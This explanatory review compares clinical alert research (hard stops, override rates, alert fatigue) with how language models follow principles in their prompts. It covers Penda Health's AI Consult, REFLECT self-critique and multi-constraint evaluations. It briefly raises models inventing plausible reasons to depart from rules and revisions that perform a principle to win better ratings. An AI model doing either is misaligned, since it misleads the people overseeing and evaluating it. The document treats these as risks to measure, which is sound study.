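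Fewer studies have directly tested letting doctors act from within the prompt, and doctors do not always welcome this feature. In a trial of alerts about heart failure drugs, doctors who placed an order from within the alert signed only about a third of the orders to start a drug and about one in eight of those to adjust a dose. Some may have wanted to look at the patient's record before signing.

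### When a prompt is too hard to refuse

If asking for a reason helps, making it even harder to proceed might help more. Brian Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in the trial of warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole that ended early. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either a nearly hard stop or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist called to recommend stopping the combination.

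According to Roshanov and colleagues, the alert let doctors go ahead only if the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia. Doctors with any other reason had to contact the pharmacist. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, which generated 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

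This is a very large effect for this field. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because treatment was delayed for four patients in the hard-stop group, two needing the antibiotic and two needing warfarin. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine.

The trial's measure of success could not have revealed this problem, because a doctor who gave up on an antibiotic her patient urgently needed would have counted as a desired response, just like one who switched to a safer drug. The hard stop produced roughly 85 more desired responses than the control group's rate would have, but also four known delays. Whether it was worth those delays depends on how many bleeds it prevented, which a trial with 342 alerts was too small to measure.

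A milder demand may achieve too little. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared two alerts about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination that can cause bleeding. The alert that required the clinician to respond worked no better than an ordinary commercial alert that required no response. The trial directly tested something close to the feature that the reviews favour, and its result counts against the idea that any required response will help.

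Prompts can also do harm when the guidance itself does not suit the patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a hospital where surgical-site infections rose after it introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

A prompt can carry a risk even if it doesn't block anything. In a trial published in 2021, Perry Wilson's team at Yale randomised 6,030 hospital patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For half of them, the clinician saw a pop-up alert about the injury, with an order set they could use. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of the others had died, started dialysis or developed a more severe injury, so the alerts made no detectable difference overall.

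At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of the patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. This could be chance, since these hospitals had only 765 of the patients and the team examined each hospital separately. The changes in care that the team measured did not seem to explain the higher death rate. But the difference is large enough that a hospital should not assume an informative alert is harmless, or that an alert tested in one setting will have the same effect in another.

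### A language model that checks clinicians' decisions

Most of these trials used fixed rules. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried several kinds of prompt, including one that a language model generates. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports the results.

Penda's first system, introduced in 2019, used decision trees for common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time and had no control group. The decision trees covered too few of the situations clinicians faced. In 2024 Penda added a language model that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and they often did not act on its advice even when it was correct.

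The version in the study, AI Consult, automatically sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a part of it, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before changing or keeping her decision.

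Penda had to change when the check ran and what triggered a red warning. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The model also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda rewrote the prompt to explain when to use each colour, with examples.

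The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the warnings. For the other half, the software ran silently, which let the researchers see what it would have flagged. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the clinician was in.

In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Error rates fell by about 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points, close to the average gain of 5.8 points in Kwan's review, although the measures differ. Errors in taking the patient's history fell most, by 32%. The doctors who judged errors worked from written records, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete, so some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

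Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Roshanov's finding about developers' own evaluations is a reason to want an independent trial. Still, random assignment and blinded ratings make this study stronger than most such evaluations.

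The colour of the warnings partly predicted treatment errors. The raters found these errors in 68% of visits where the last warning about treatment was red, and still found them in 34% where it was green. The colour did not predict errors in decisions about tests.

In the first month, Penda trained the clinicians and then left them to use the tool. Treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could easily have been chance. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the group that saw no warnings. Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how to use the tool, managers coached clinicians individually, and each clinician was shown how often she left warnings unresolved and how she ranked among her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the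 other group.

This supports Sarkar and Samal's view that prompts need other measures around them, but the coaching was not the only change. During the first month, Penda also made the software much faster and revised its thresholds, and clinicians gained experience over time. The confidence intervals for treatment errors in the two periods also overlap. To isolate the effect of the coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who saw the warnings.

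The clinicians also seem to have learned. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group.

### Hypotheses for language models

In AI Consult, GPT-4o writes prompts for clinicians and also receives guidance at inference time, through a summary of clinical guidelines that Penda puts in its prompt. Penda's experience with the thresholds suggests that examples can help a model apply such guidance, but this evidence comes from product testing, not a controlled experiment. The rest of the clinical evidence concerns people. It suggests three hypotheses about models, which none of the studies above tests.

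*A principle will have more effect if it names an action.* The airline's rule tells Claude what to avoid, but not what to do instead. A more specific version might tell Claude to explain that staff can't discuss the weather and to give the flight's current status. The clinical evidence for this is weak. Kawamoto's group found that recommendations worked better than assessments, but Kwan's group found no difference, and making recommendations more specific did not help in direct tests.

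*A principle will have more effect if it arrives while the model can still easily change course.* For Penda's clinicians, that meant before they had explained the plan to the patient. An agent that handles refunds might need to check the company's policy before promising a customer money, because afterwards it would have to break either the promise or the policy. Kawamoto's review and Penda's testing support this for clinicians, but Roshanov's review does not.

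*A model will follow a principle more reliably if it must state a reason before departing from it.* All three reviews found this association in clinicians, but the mechanism may not carry over. Writing a reason takes time, so a busy doctor may follow the advice partly to avoid writing one. A model can write a reason almost instantly, and it may produce a plausible one for whatever it was going to do anyway. If the requirement helps models, it is more likely because they have to consider whether the rule applies before acting, or because developers can read the reasons and correct rules that often give the wrong advice.

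The warfarin trial also suggests how to test this last hypothesis. The developer should include test cases where following the principle is a mistake, and count how often the model follows it anyway. Otherwise, a requirement that makes the model stop making justified exceptions would look like a success.

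## Why do clinicians override most alerts?

Unlike the warfarin alert that Strom's team designed, most alerts are easy to dismiss, and clinicians usually dismiss them. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that researchers judged inappropriate varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

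Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, measured uptake across all kinds of decision support. They defined uptake as the number of times clinicians used a system divided by the number of times they could have. The average was 34.2% (23.2% to 47.1%). Override rates can't be worked out from this figure, because a doctor can open a recommendation, read it and still reject it. But low uptake helps explain why the average gains in trials are so small. If clinicians use a system for a third of their eligible patients, it has little chance of changing care for the rest.

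The uptake figure comes from a small and possibly unusual group of trials. Of 443 studies that otherwise qualified for the review, only 55 (12.4%) reported uptake. When a trial finds no effect and doesn't report uptake, readers can't tell whether clinicians rejected the advice or never looked at it.

### Appropriate and inappropriate overrides

An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are ignoring good advice. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts and override 90. One reads them all and finds that 90 don't fit her patients. The other dismisses 90 without reading them, including several that could have prevented harm.

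To tell these doctors apart, researchers have to go back to the patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and describes the usual method. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then check overrides against the criteria and the chart. For instance, an override with the reason "will monitor as recommended" might count as appropriate if earlier evidence suggests that monitoring protects such patients.

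One of the studies in the review, from intensive care units, shows how little the override rate reveals about the quality of the decisions:

| Type of alert | Share of alerts that clinicians overrode | Share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |
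| Drug or dose unsuitable for poor kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |

Clinicians overrode nearly all the kidney alerts, and the reviewers agreed with most of those decisions. They overrode very few of the alerts about older patients, but most of those few overrides were mistakes. Dose alerts had almost the same override rate as kidney alerts, yet fewer than half of the dose overrides were appropriate. (The reviewers examined only selected kinds of alert within each type, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same alerts.)

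Reviewers' judgements of which overrides were appropriate have problems too. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides they considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. Two studies, both in intensive care units, found 0% and 82%. Doctors in similar units are unlikely to differ that much in skill, so much of the gap probably comes from which alerts each hospital displayed and how strict each study's criteria were. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but they were applying the same written criteria, so their agreement doesn't show that the criteria were right.

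Asking doctors why they override alerts doesn't settle the matter either. Clinicians most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that reasons such as "will monitor" gave little insight into alert fatigue. A doctor can pick that reason from a menu whether they have a careful plan or just want to close the alert.

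Some overrides are clearly neglect. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a survey in which most physicians recognised that prescription alerts were important, but over half admitted that they occasionally deleted them without reading them thoroughly. This neglect also seems to harm patients. In the review by Poly's group, all five studies that looked at patient harm linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries from drugs.

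A developer who counts how often a model departs from a principle has the same difficulty, because someone has to read the conversations to tell which departures were mistakes. Suppose the airline finds that its assistant broke the weather rule in 2% of conversations. In some, the assistant may have guessed at a departure time, which the rule was meant to prevent. In others, a passenger may have asked whether to move away from the windows during a tornado warning, and the assistant was right to answer.

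### Overload and desensitisation

People usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms, overload and desensitisation, which have different remedies. If clinicians are overloaded, a hospital needs to send fewer uninformative alerts or simplify the work. If clinicians have grown used to their alerts, it could retire old alerts or change how alerts look.

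Ancker's team tested both mechanisms using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, so a clinician who closed a vaccine reminder and ordered the vaccine in her usual way would have counted as overriding it.

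If overload was the cause, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers could not read more than a million alerts to find the uninformative ones, so they used repeats as a stand-in, meaning alerts a clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats.

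Acceptance was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit (ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82), which would be a fall from 20% to 14%, for example. It was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A clinician's yearly number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so being busy did not seem to matter in itself.

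Arithmetic could explain part of the result for repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode it again 87.9% of the time, so more repeats would lower a clinician's average acceptance even if she treated her other reminders as before. But even if clinicians had accepted none of the repeats, raising the repeats' share from 26% to 31% would have lowered average acceptance by only about 7%, and they did accept some. The observed fall of 10% suggests that clinicians with many repeats also responded less to their other reminders, although this is uncertain because the confidence interval (5% to 14%) includes 7%.

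If each extra reminder reduces the response to all of them, adding a good reminder can lower the total number of recommended actions that clinicians take. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders in a visit and accepts each 20% of the time, which is close to the typical figures in the study. The expected number of acceptances is 0.60. A fourth reminder cuts the chance of accepting each one to 14%, so the expected number falls to 0.56. A fifth cuts the chance to 9.8% and the expected number to 0.49.

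| Reminders in the visit | Chance of accepting each, with a 30% fall per reminder | Expected acceptances | Expected acceptances if the fall is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

More generally, with a fall of 30%, adding one reminder to *n* existing ones raises the total only if

0.7 × (*n* + 1) > *n*

which is true when *n* is one or two and false from three upwards. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, so on these figures many clinicians were already past the point where another reminder would help.

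This calculation assumes that an association observed across clinicians is causal, and it may not be. Nobody gave the same clinician more reminders and measured what happened. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, and their doctors may skip a screening reminder because something more urgent needs attention. The researchers adjusted for how many conditions a clinician's patients had, but only with a rough average. They also found that each additional *drug* alert per visit was associated with 1.9 times the acceptance of reminders, which overload would not explain. They suspect an unmeasured difference, such as patients who take many medicines. An unmeasured difference could also have produced some of the 30% fall. The last column of the table uses the mildest effect within the confidence interval, at which the fourth and fifth reminders still add a little.

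If clinicians become desensitised to reminders, their response to a new one should be highest in its first months and then decline. Ancker's team could test this on only six reminders that were new and common enough, using data from 46 clinicians. The response to one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then fell, which the researchers think happened because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The response to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three had no clear trend. The researchers concluded that the data did not support desensitisation.

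### Evidence that responses do decline

An earlier study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), did find a decline. It followed 178 physicians who received alerts about patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35%, dropping by 2.7% in each successive period. Ancker and colleagues cite this as 2.7% per week, but according to Health Data Management's *Study*, each period lasted two weeks. Two-week periods fit the overall decline better. From 50%, a 2.7% drop every week would leave the rate below 20% after 36 weeks, while a 2.7% drop every two weeks would leave it at about 31%.

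Over six months, a decline at this pace would reduce the response rate by about 30%. Ancker's test of six reminders could have missed a decline that gradual. The two studies also covered different kinds of alert, and doctors may stop responding to recruitment alerts, which are for research, more readily than to reminders about their own patients' care. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell faster than the response rate, from about 33% to 9%. Some of this drop may not be due to fatigue, because a physician who has already considered most of her eligible patients has fewer left to refer.

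A much larger study of one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, provides better evidence. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) analysed 55,649 visits in which a questionnaire had indicated at least mild depression. The alert appeared beside the doctor's work without interrupting it. The doctor could record a diagnosis, open further guidance, or note that the patient was already in treatment or had refused it. Because these options covered most reasonable responses, ignoring the alert is harder to excuse than overriding a typical drug warning.

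The researchers counted how many non-drug alerts each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjustment for doctor and patient characteristics, the chance of a response was 39% for doctors who had seen fewer than 125 alerts and 42% for those who had seen between 125 and 333. It fell to 32% in the next group and to 20% among doctors who had seen more than 720. Other alerts in the same visit mattered less. The chance of a response was 35% when there were none and 30% when there were three or more.

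This complicates Ancker's result, since past exposure seems to matter more here than the load within a visit. Some doctors being less responsive in general probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the results barely changed when the researchers compared each doctor with herself at different times. But they did not adjust for how many patients a doctor had recently seen, so a high alert count may partly reflect a busy few months.

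The two studies can both be right if doctors learn how much alerts *in general* are worth reading. Murad's group counted exposure to all reminders, whereas Ancker's desensitisation test followed the response to individual new ones. A doctor whose last 700 alerts were mostly useless might give little attention to the next one, however good it is. The response to a new reminder would then be weak from the start, instead of starting strong and fading. Ancker and colleagues mention a related idea called probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. If so, doctors are reacting fairly sensibly to a poor source of information, and changing the look of an alert would do less than removing the useless ones. None of these studies tests this directly.

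The wider literature is no more settled. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022) reviewed 60 articles and identified 75 factors they linked to the acceptance of drug alerts. Alert frequency was one of only two factors that had significant effects in opposite directions in different studies. Researchers had tested just 12 of the factors in intervention studies.

### What counts as alert fatigue

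The term "alert fatigue" comes from "alarm fatigue", which *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces to research on aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. In medicine it is still loosely defined. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found one that stated how to decide whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts, a suspected cause of alert fatigue, as a proxy for it. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

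If a hospital assumes that alert fatigue causes every high override rate, it may remove or narrow an alert that clinicians are ignoring for another reason, such as a display that does not make the danger clear. Ray and colleagues warn that the narrower alert could then miss patients who need it.

They propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses, measured from an established baseline and after accounting for other influences. By this standard, the 79.8% override rate is not evidence of fatigue, because it has no baseline and doesn't separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Murad's study comes closer to showing fatigue, since the response to the depression alert fell from 50–60% of visits to much lower levels after the number of competing alerts doubled in June 2019.

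The proposal is untested, and it would miss some cases. For example, a doctor who starts work at a hospital with thousands of useless alerts might learn to ignore them within days, so her rate of appropriate responses would be low from the beginning and would never decline. Measuring appropriateness also takes a lot of chart review, which is presumably why so few studies do it.

Ray's group also suggests a simpler check, comparing override rates across types of alert. If fatigue were the main cause, the rates should be similar. In the intensive care study, they ranged from 2.3% to 97.1%, so those clinicians were evidently still distinguishing between alerts. In one study in *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, clinicians also accepted drug interaction alerts more often when the interaction was more severe, and doctors in Murad's study responded more often when the patient's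 depression score was higher. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though it may still reduce the response to every type of alert.

### Causes other than fatigue

Clinicians sometimes read an alert and disagree with it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews at a Boston hospital, where one clinician often disagreed with the warning about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and could not recall ever catching a new case because of it. Another was willing to tolerate false alarms about more serious dangers. Training may also affect how often clinicians disagree. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners and physicians both accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but nurse practitioners were about four and a half times as likely to accept them, perhaps because they have had less training in pharmacology and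 so have less reason to think they know better.

A doctor may also have information that the software lacks. The overrides that Poly and colleagues collected include cases where the medication list was out of date, the patient did not have the recorded allergy, or the patient was not pregnant. A warning about duplicate drugs can appear while a doctor is switching a patient from one drug to another, because both are briefly on the list. In these cases the rule may be sound but not apply. Kouri's findings fit this explanation, since uptake was higher when the developers had formally checked whether the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate.

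Clinicians also override repeat alerts partly because the software may have no record that they have already considered and accepted the risk. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes alerts that used patients' genes to warn about common painkillers. Clinicians were more likely to override these alerts if the patient had taken the drug before, and more likely to accept them if prescriptions were more than 409 days apart. If a patient has done well on a drug for years, a monthly renewal gives the doctor no new reason to stop it.

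Clinicians also override alerts, even correct ones, because they arrive while the clinician is trying to do something else. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with Australian junior doctors, who quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One said they open a chart "with a very specific goal", and that updating the patient's resuscitation plan is not a priority at that moment. Some of the doctors felt less fatigue from alerts they found useless, because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that asks about fatigue would therefore miss clinicians who ignore alerts without feeling tired of them. Removing the interruption may not reduce overrides, though, because before-and-after studies found that clinicians accepted more alerts when the alerts interrupted them.

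Clinicians may also override alerts because of obstacles outside the software. Uptake in Kouri's review was higher when a project had identified and addressed other barriers to the recommended care, such as the price of a drug. A doctor whose patient can't afford the recommended drug is likely to override the alert however well it is worded.

Liability could also contribute, although these studies did not measure it. Software companies and hospitals might keep weak alerts because they fear blame if they remove a warning and a patient is later harmed, whereas they may face little blame for one more warning that doctors ignore. Liability could also discourage doctors from overriding alerts, because each override leaves a record that might look bad in court. If this worried most doctors, they would presumably override fewer than four in five alerts. It might instead encourage them to choose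 a defensible reason from the menu, which would also help explain the popularity of "will monitor".

Several of these causes could also affect a language model. For example, a model can receive a sound rule without the facts it needs to tell whether the rule applies. Overload is easier to test in a model than in a hospital, because a developer can give the same model the same task with three rules in its prompt and then with thirty.

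## How well do models follow principles written in the prompt?

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind since 2025, and it helps to know first how a system prompt affects a model at all. A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the program running the model picks one. The system prompt stands at the start of that text. If *S* is the system prompt, *U* is the user's message and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then

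P(reply | *S*, *U*) = P(*y*₁ | *S*, *U*) × P(*y*₂ | *S*, *U*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *S*, *U*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The system prompt appears in every term, so the airline's weather rule can influence every word of a reply, even a reply about baggage, but only by changing the word's probability. Hospital software shows a warning whenever a rule's condition holds, whereas a model has no separate step that checks whether a rule applies or whether the finished reply obeyed it, unless the developer adds one or the model writes out the check itself.

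Even so, principles in the prompt can have a very large effect. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on a constitution of twelve principles. A larger model scored the replies from 1 (completely violates the principle) to 5 (completely conforms). The average was 1.68 without the principles in the prompt and 4.55 with them. Guideline prompts raise the rate at which doctors provide recommended care by only about six percentage points, but the comparison is unfair because doctors mostly know the guidelines already. The researchers deliberately chose principles outside the models' training, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context, which a model has no reason to do unless somebody asks.

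Newer models also depend on written guidance. *FDE-Gym* (2026) tests models on tasks for a sponsor whose constraints are either stated in the prompt or left out. Leaving them out lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by an average of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Opus 5.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.62.

### Having the model check its own draft

Bell and colleagues propose REFLECT, a method that adds the missing check by having the model review its own answer, with no training needed. In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun for protection, and under the constitution the model should consider all cultural perspectives, keep to its role as an AI assistant, ask for missing context and be concise.

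1. *Answer.* The model receives the constitution with the question and writes a draft. In the example, the draft lists licensed dealers, sporting goods stores and gun shows, and advises the user to check local law.
2. *Self-evaluate.* The model rates its draft against each principle from 1 to 5. It gives itself 2 for cultural perspectives, 3 for asking about context and 4 for the rest. In the experiments, any score below 3 triggered a revision. Otherwise the draft went out unchanged.
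3. *Critique.* The model explains what is wrong under the principle with the low score. Here, the draft overlooks that some communities treat gun ownership as part of their identity while others put safety and restrictions first.
4. *Revise.* The model rewrites the answer and adds a neutral passage about those differences.

The revision made this answer longer, although one of the principles asked for concision.

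Bell's group tested REFLECT on 500 questions from each of two datasets that researchers use to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows how often replies violated a principle, averaged over the principles.

| Constitution | Model | Violations with the principles in the prompt only | Violations with REFLECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% |
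| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1 mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in every case, and most of the drops are too large to dismiss, but the smallest, from 4.0% to 2.9%, is less certain. The model that judged the replies agreed with human raters 81% to 89% of the time on whether a reply violated a principle. That is about as often as the humans agreed with one another, but the errors could still be larger than one percentage point. A revision written to satisfy a named principle may also display that principle more conspicuously, which could get it a better rating without improving its substance. Bell and colleagues suspect something similar of the models they later fine-tuned on REFLECT's output.

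The REFLECT paper suggests that its method works because models are better at spotting violations in a finished draft than at avoiding them while writing. This is plausible because a model can draw only on the words already there while writing, but has the whole draft in view during the critique. REFLECT also checks the draft before anyone has read it, which avoids the problem with Penda's early checks, which came after the clinician had told the patient the plan.

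With the twelve unfamiliar principles, GPT-4.1 mini used an average of 3,717 tokens per question with REFLECT, five times the 742 it used with the constitution alone. With a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the model's training already covered, REFLECT used 3.7 times as many tokens and reduced violations only from 0.27% to 0.20%. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, found a similar ratio on a mostly different set of models, 3,487 tokens against 961, before training the models to do the checking unprompted. A developer would probably want to pay for the extra tokens only where the principles are unusual or a violation would have serious consequences.

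### When every rule has to hold

REFLECT's results are for one principle at a time, but a developer usually wants a reply to respect all of them. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and its failures are independent of one another, then

P(all *n* rules followed) = *pⁿ*

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all of 10 rules in 60% of its replies and all of 20 rules in 36%. To follow all 20 in 95% of its replies, it would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate of 7.7% on twelve principles would leave 38% of its replies free of violations, and REFLECT would raise that to 66%.

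The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as rules accumulate and that failures are independent. The Constraint Saturation Evaluation, from August 2026, tests both assumptions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, wrote programs to check 36 types of constraint and gave 15 models tasks with one to twelve constraints each. A typical task is to write a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters and mentions "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Another program removed combinations that no text could satisfy. The evaluation included 4,527 tasks and 369,753 checks, none of which relied on a model's judgement.

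The chance of meeting any one constraint fell steadily as their number, *k*, rose:

share of constraints met = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

The models met 72% of constraints when they had one, about 56% when they had four and about 41% when they had eight, so the rate per rule, *p*, falls as rules are added. Each additional constraint reduced the rate to 92.2% of what it had been. Vasileva fitted this curve to tasks with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

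The share of tasks in which a model met *every* constraint fell much faster, to 5.7% at eight constraints and below 2% at eleven. The 5.7% figure is far above the 0.08% that comes from multiplying 41% by itself eight times, mainly because these averages pool very unequal models. The gap therefore doesn't rule out the claim that failures are nearly independent. For example, if a strong model meets each constraint 80% of the time and a weak one 2% of the time, their average is 41%. With independent failures, the strong model meets all eight constraints in 17% of tasks and the weak one almost never does, so on average they meet all eight in about 8% of tasks.

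To test whether constraints fail independently, Vasileva measured how strongly failing one constraint correlated with failing another within each model. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average correlation was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The few strong correlations had a mechanical cause. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on the sentence count. Most failures therefore accumulate independently, and there is little to gain from looking for combinations of rules that work well together.

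The models differed enormously:

| Model | Constraints met | Tasks with every constraint met | Number of constraints at which joint success first falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

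Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer constraints than Llama 3.1 405B but completed three times as many tasks without a fault. Vasileva attributes such differences to how much a model's failures cluster in the same replies, so failures are closer to independent in the typical model than in Gemini. The test's length limit also affected some scores. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second.

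Models kept following some constraints much better than others as more were added. With eight or more constraints, a ban on one particular word kept 89% of its original success rate, because the model only has to avoid the word whenever it might come up. Success rates fell fastest for constraints that require a running count, such as an exact number of sentences. The airline's weather rule looks more like the word ban, which is mildly encouraging, although avoiding a subject takes more interpretation than avoiding a word.

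Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan before writing did not help. Having the model check and correct its own reply in a second pass raised joint success by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Bell and colleagues similarly found that REFLECT helped the smallest of three GPT-4.1 models most. Taking the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more constraints, about two-fifths of the improvement expected from five independent attempts, because models tended to repeat the same failure.

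### What counts as one more rule

In these tests, even the best model became unreliable at around seven constraints, yet commercial system prompts contain many more rules. How many rules a model can follow reliably depends heavily on what they require. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules were always the same, including a word range, a required first word and a required closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The table compares three of the models with figures calculated by assuming 95% compliance with each rule.

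| Rules | Expected if each rule holds 95% of the time | Qwen 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 58.8% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 9.4% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Qwen 27B stays very close to the simple formula. Claude Sonnet 5 starts much higher but falls faster than the formula predicts. If failures are independent, its result at ten rules implies a 99.4% success rate per rule. At that rate, 77% of its essays would be perfect at 40 rules, but only 24% were, which implies a rate of about 96.5% per rule. This looks like overload in addition to the expected compounding of failures. Part of it may come from the task, though, because the essay has to include all the required words and the rules also limit its length.

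Eliav also moved the rules from the system prompt to the user's message. With 160 rules, this raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the effect varies by model, developers have to test placement on the model they use.

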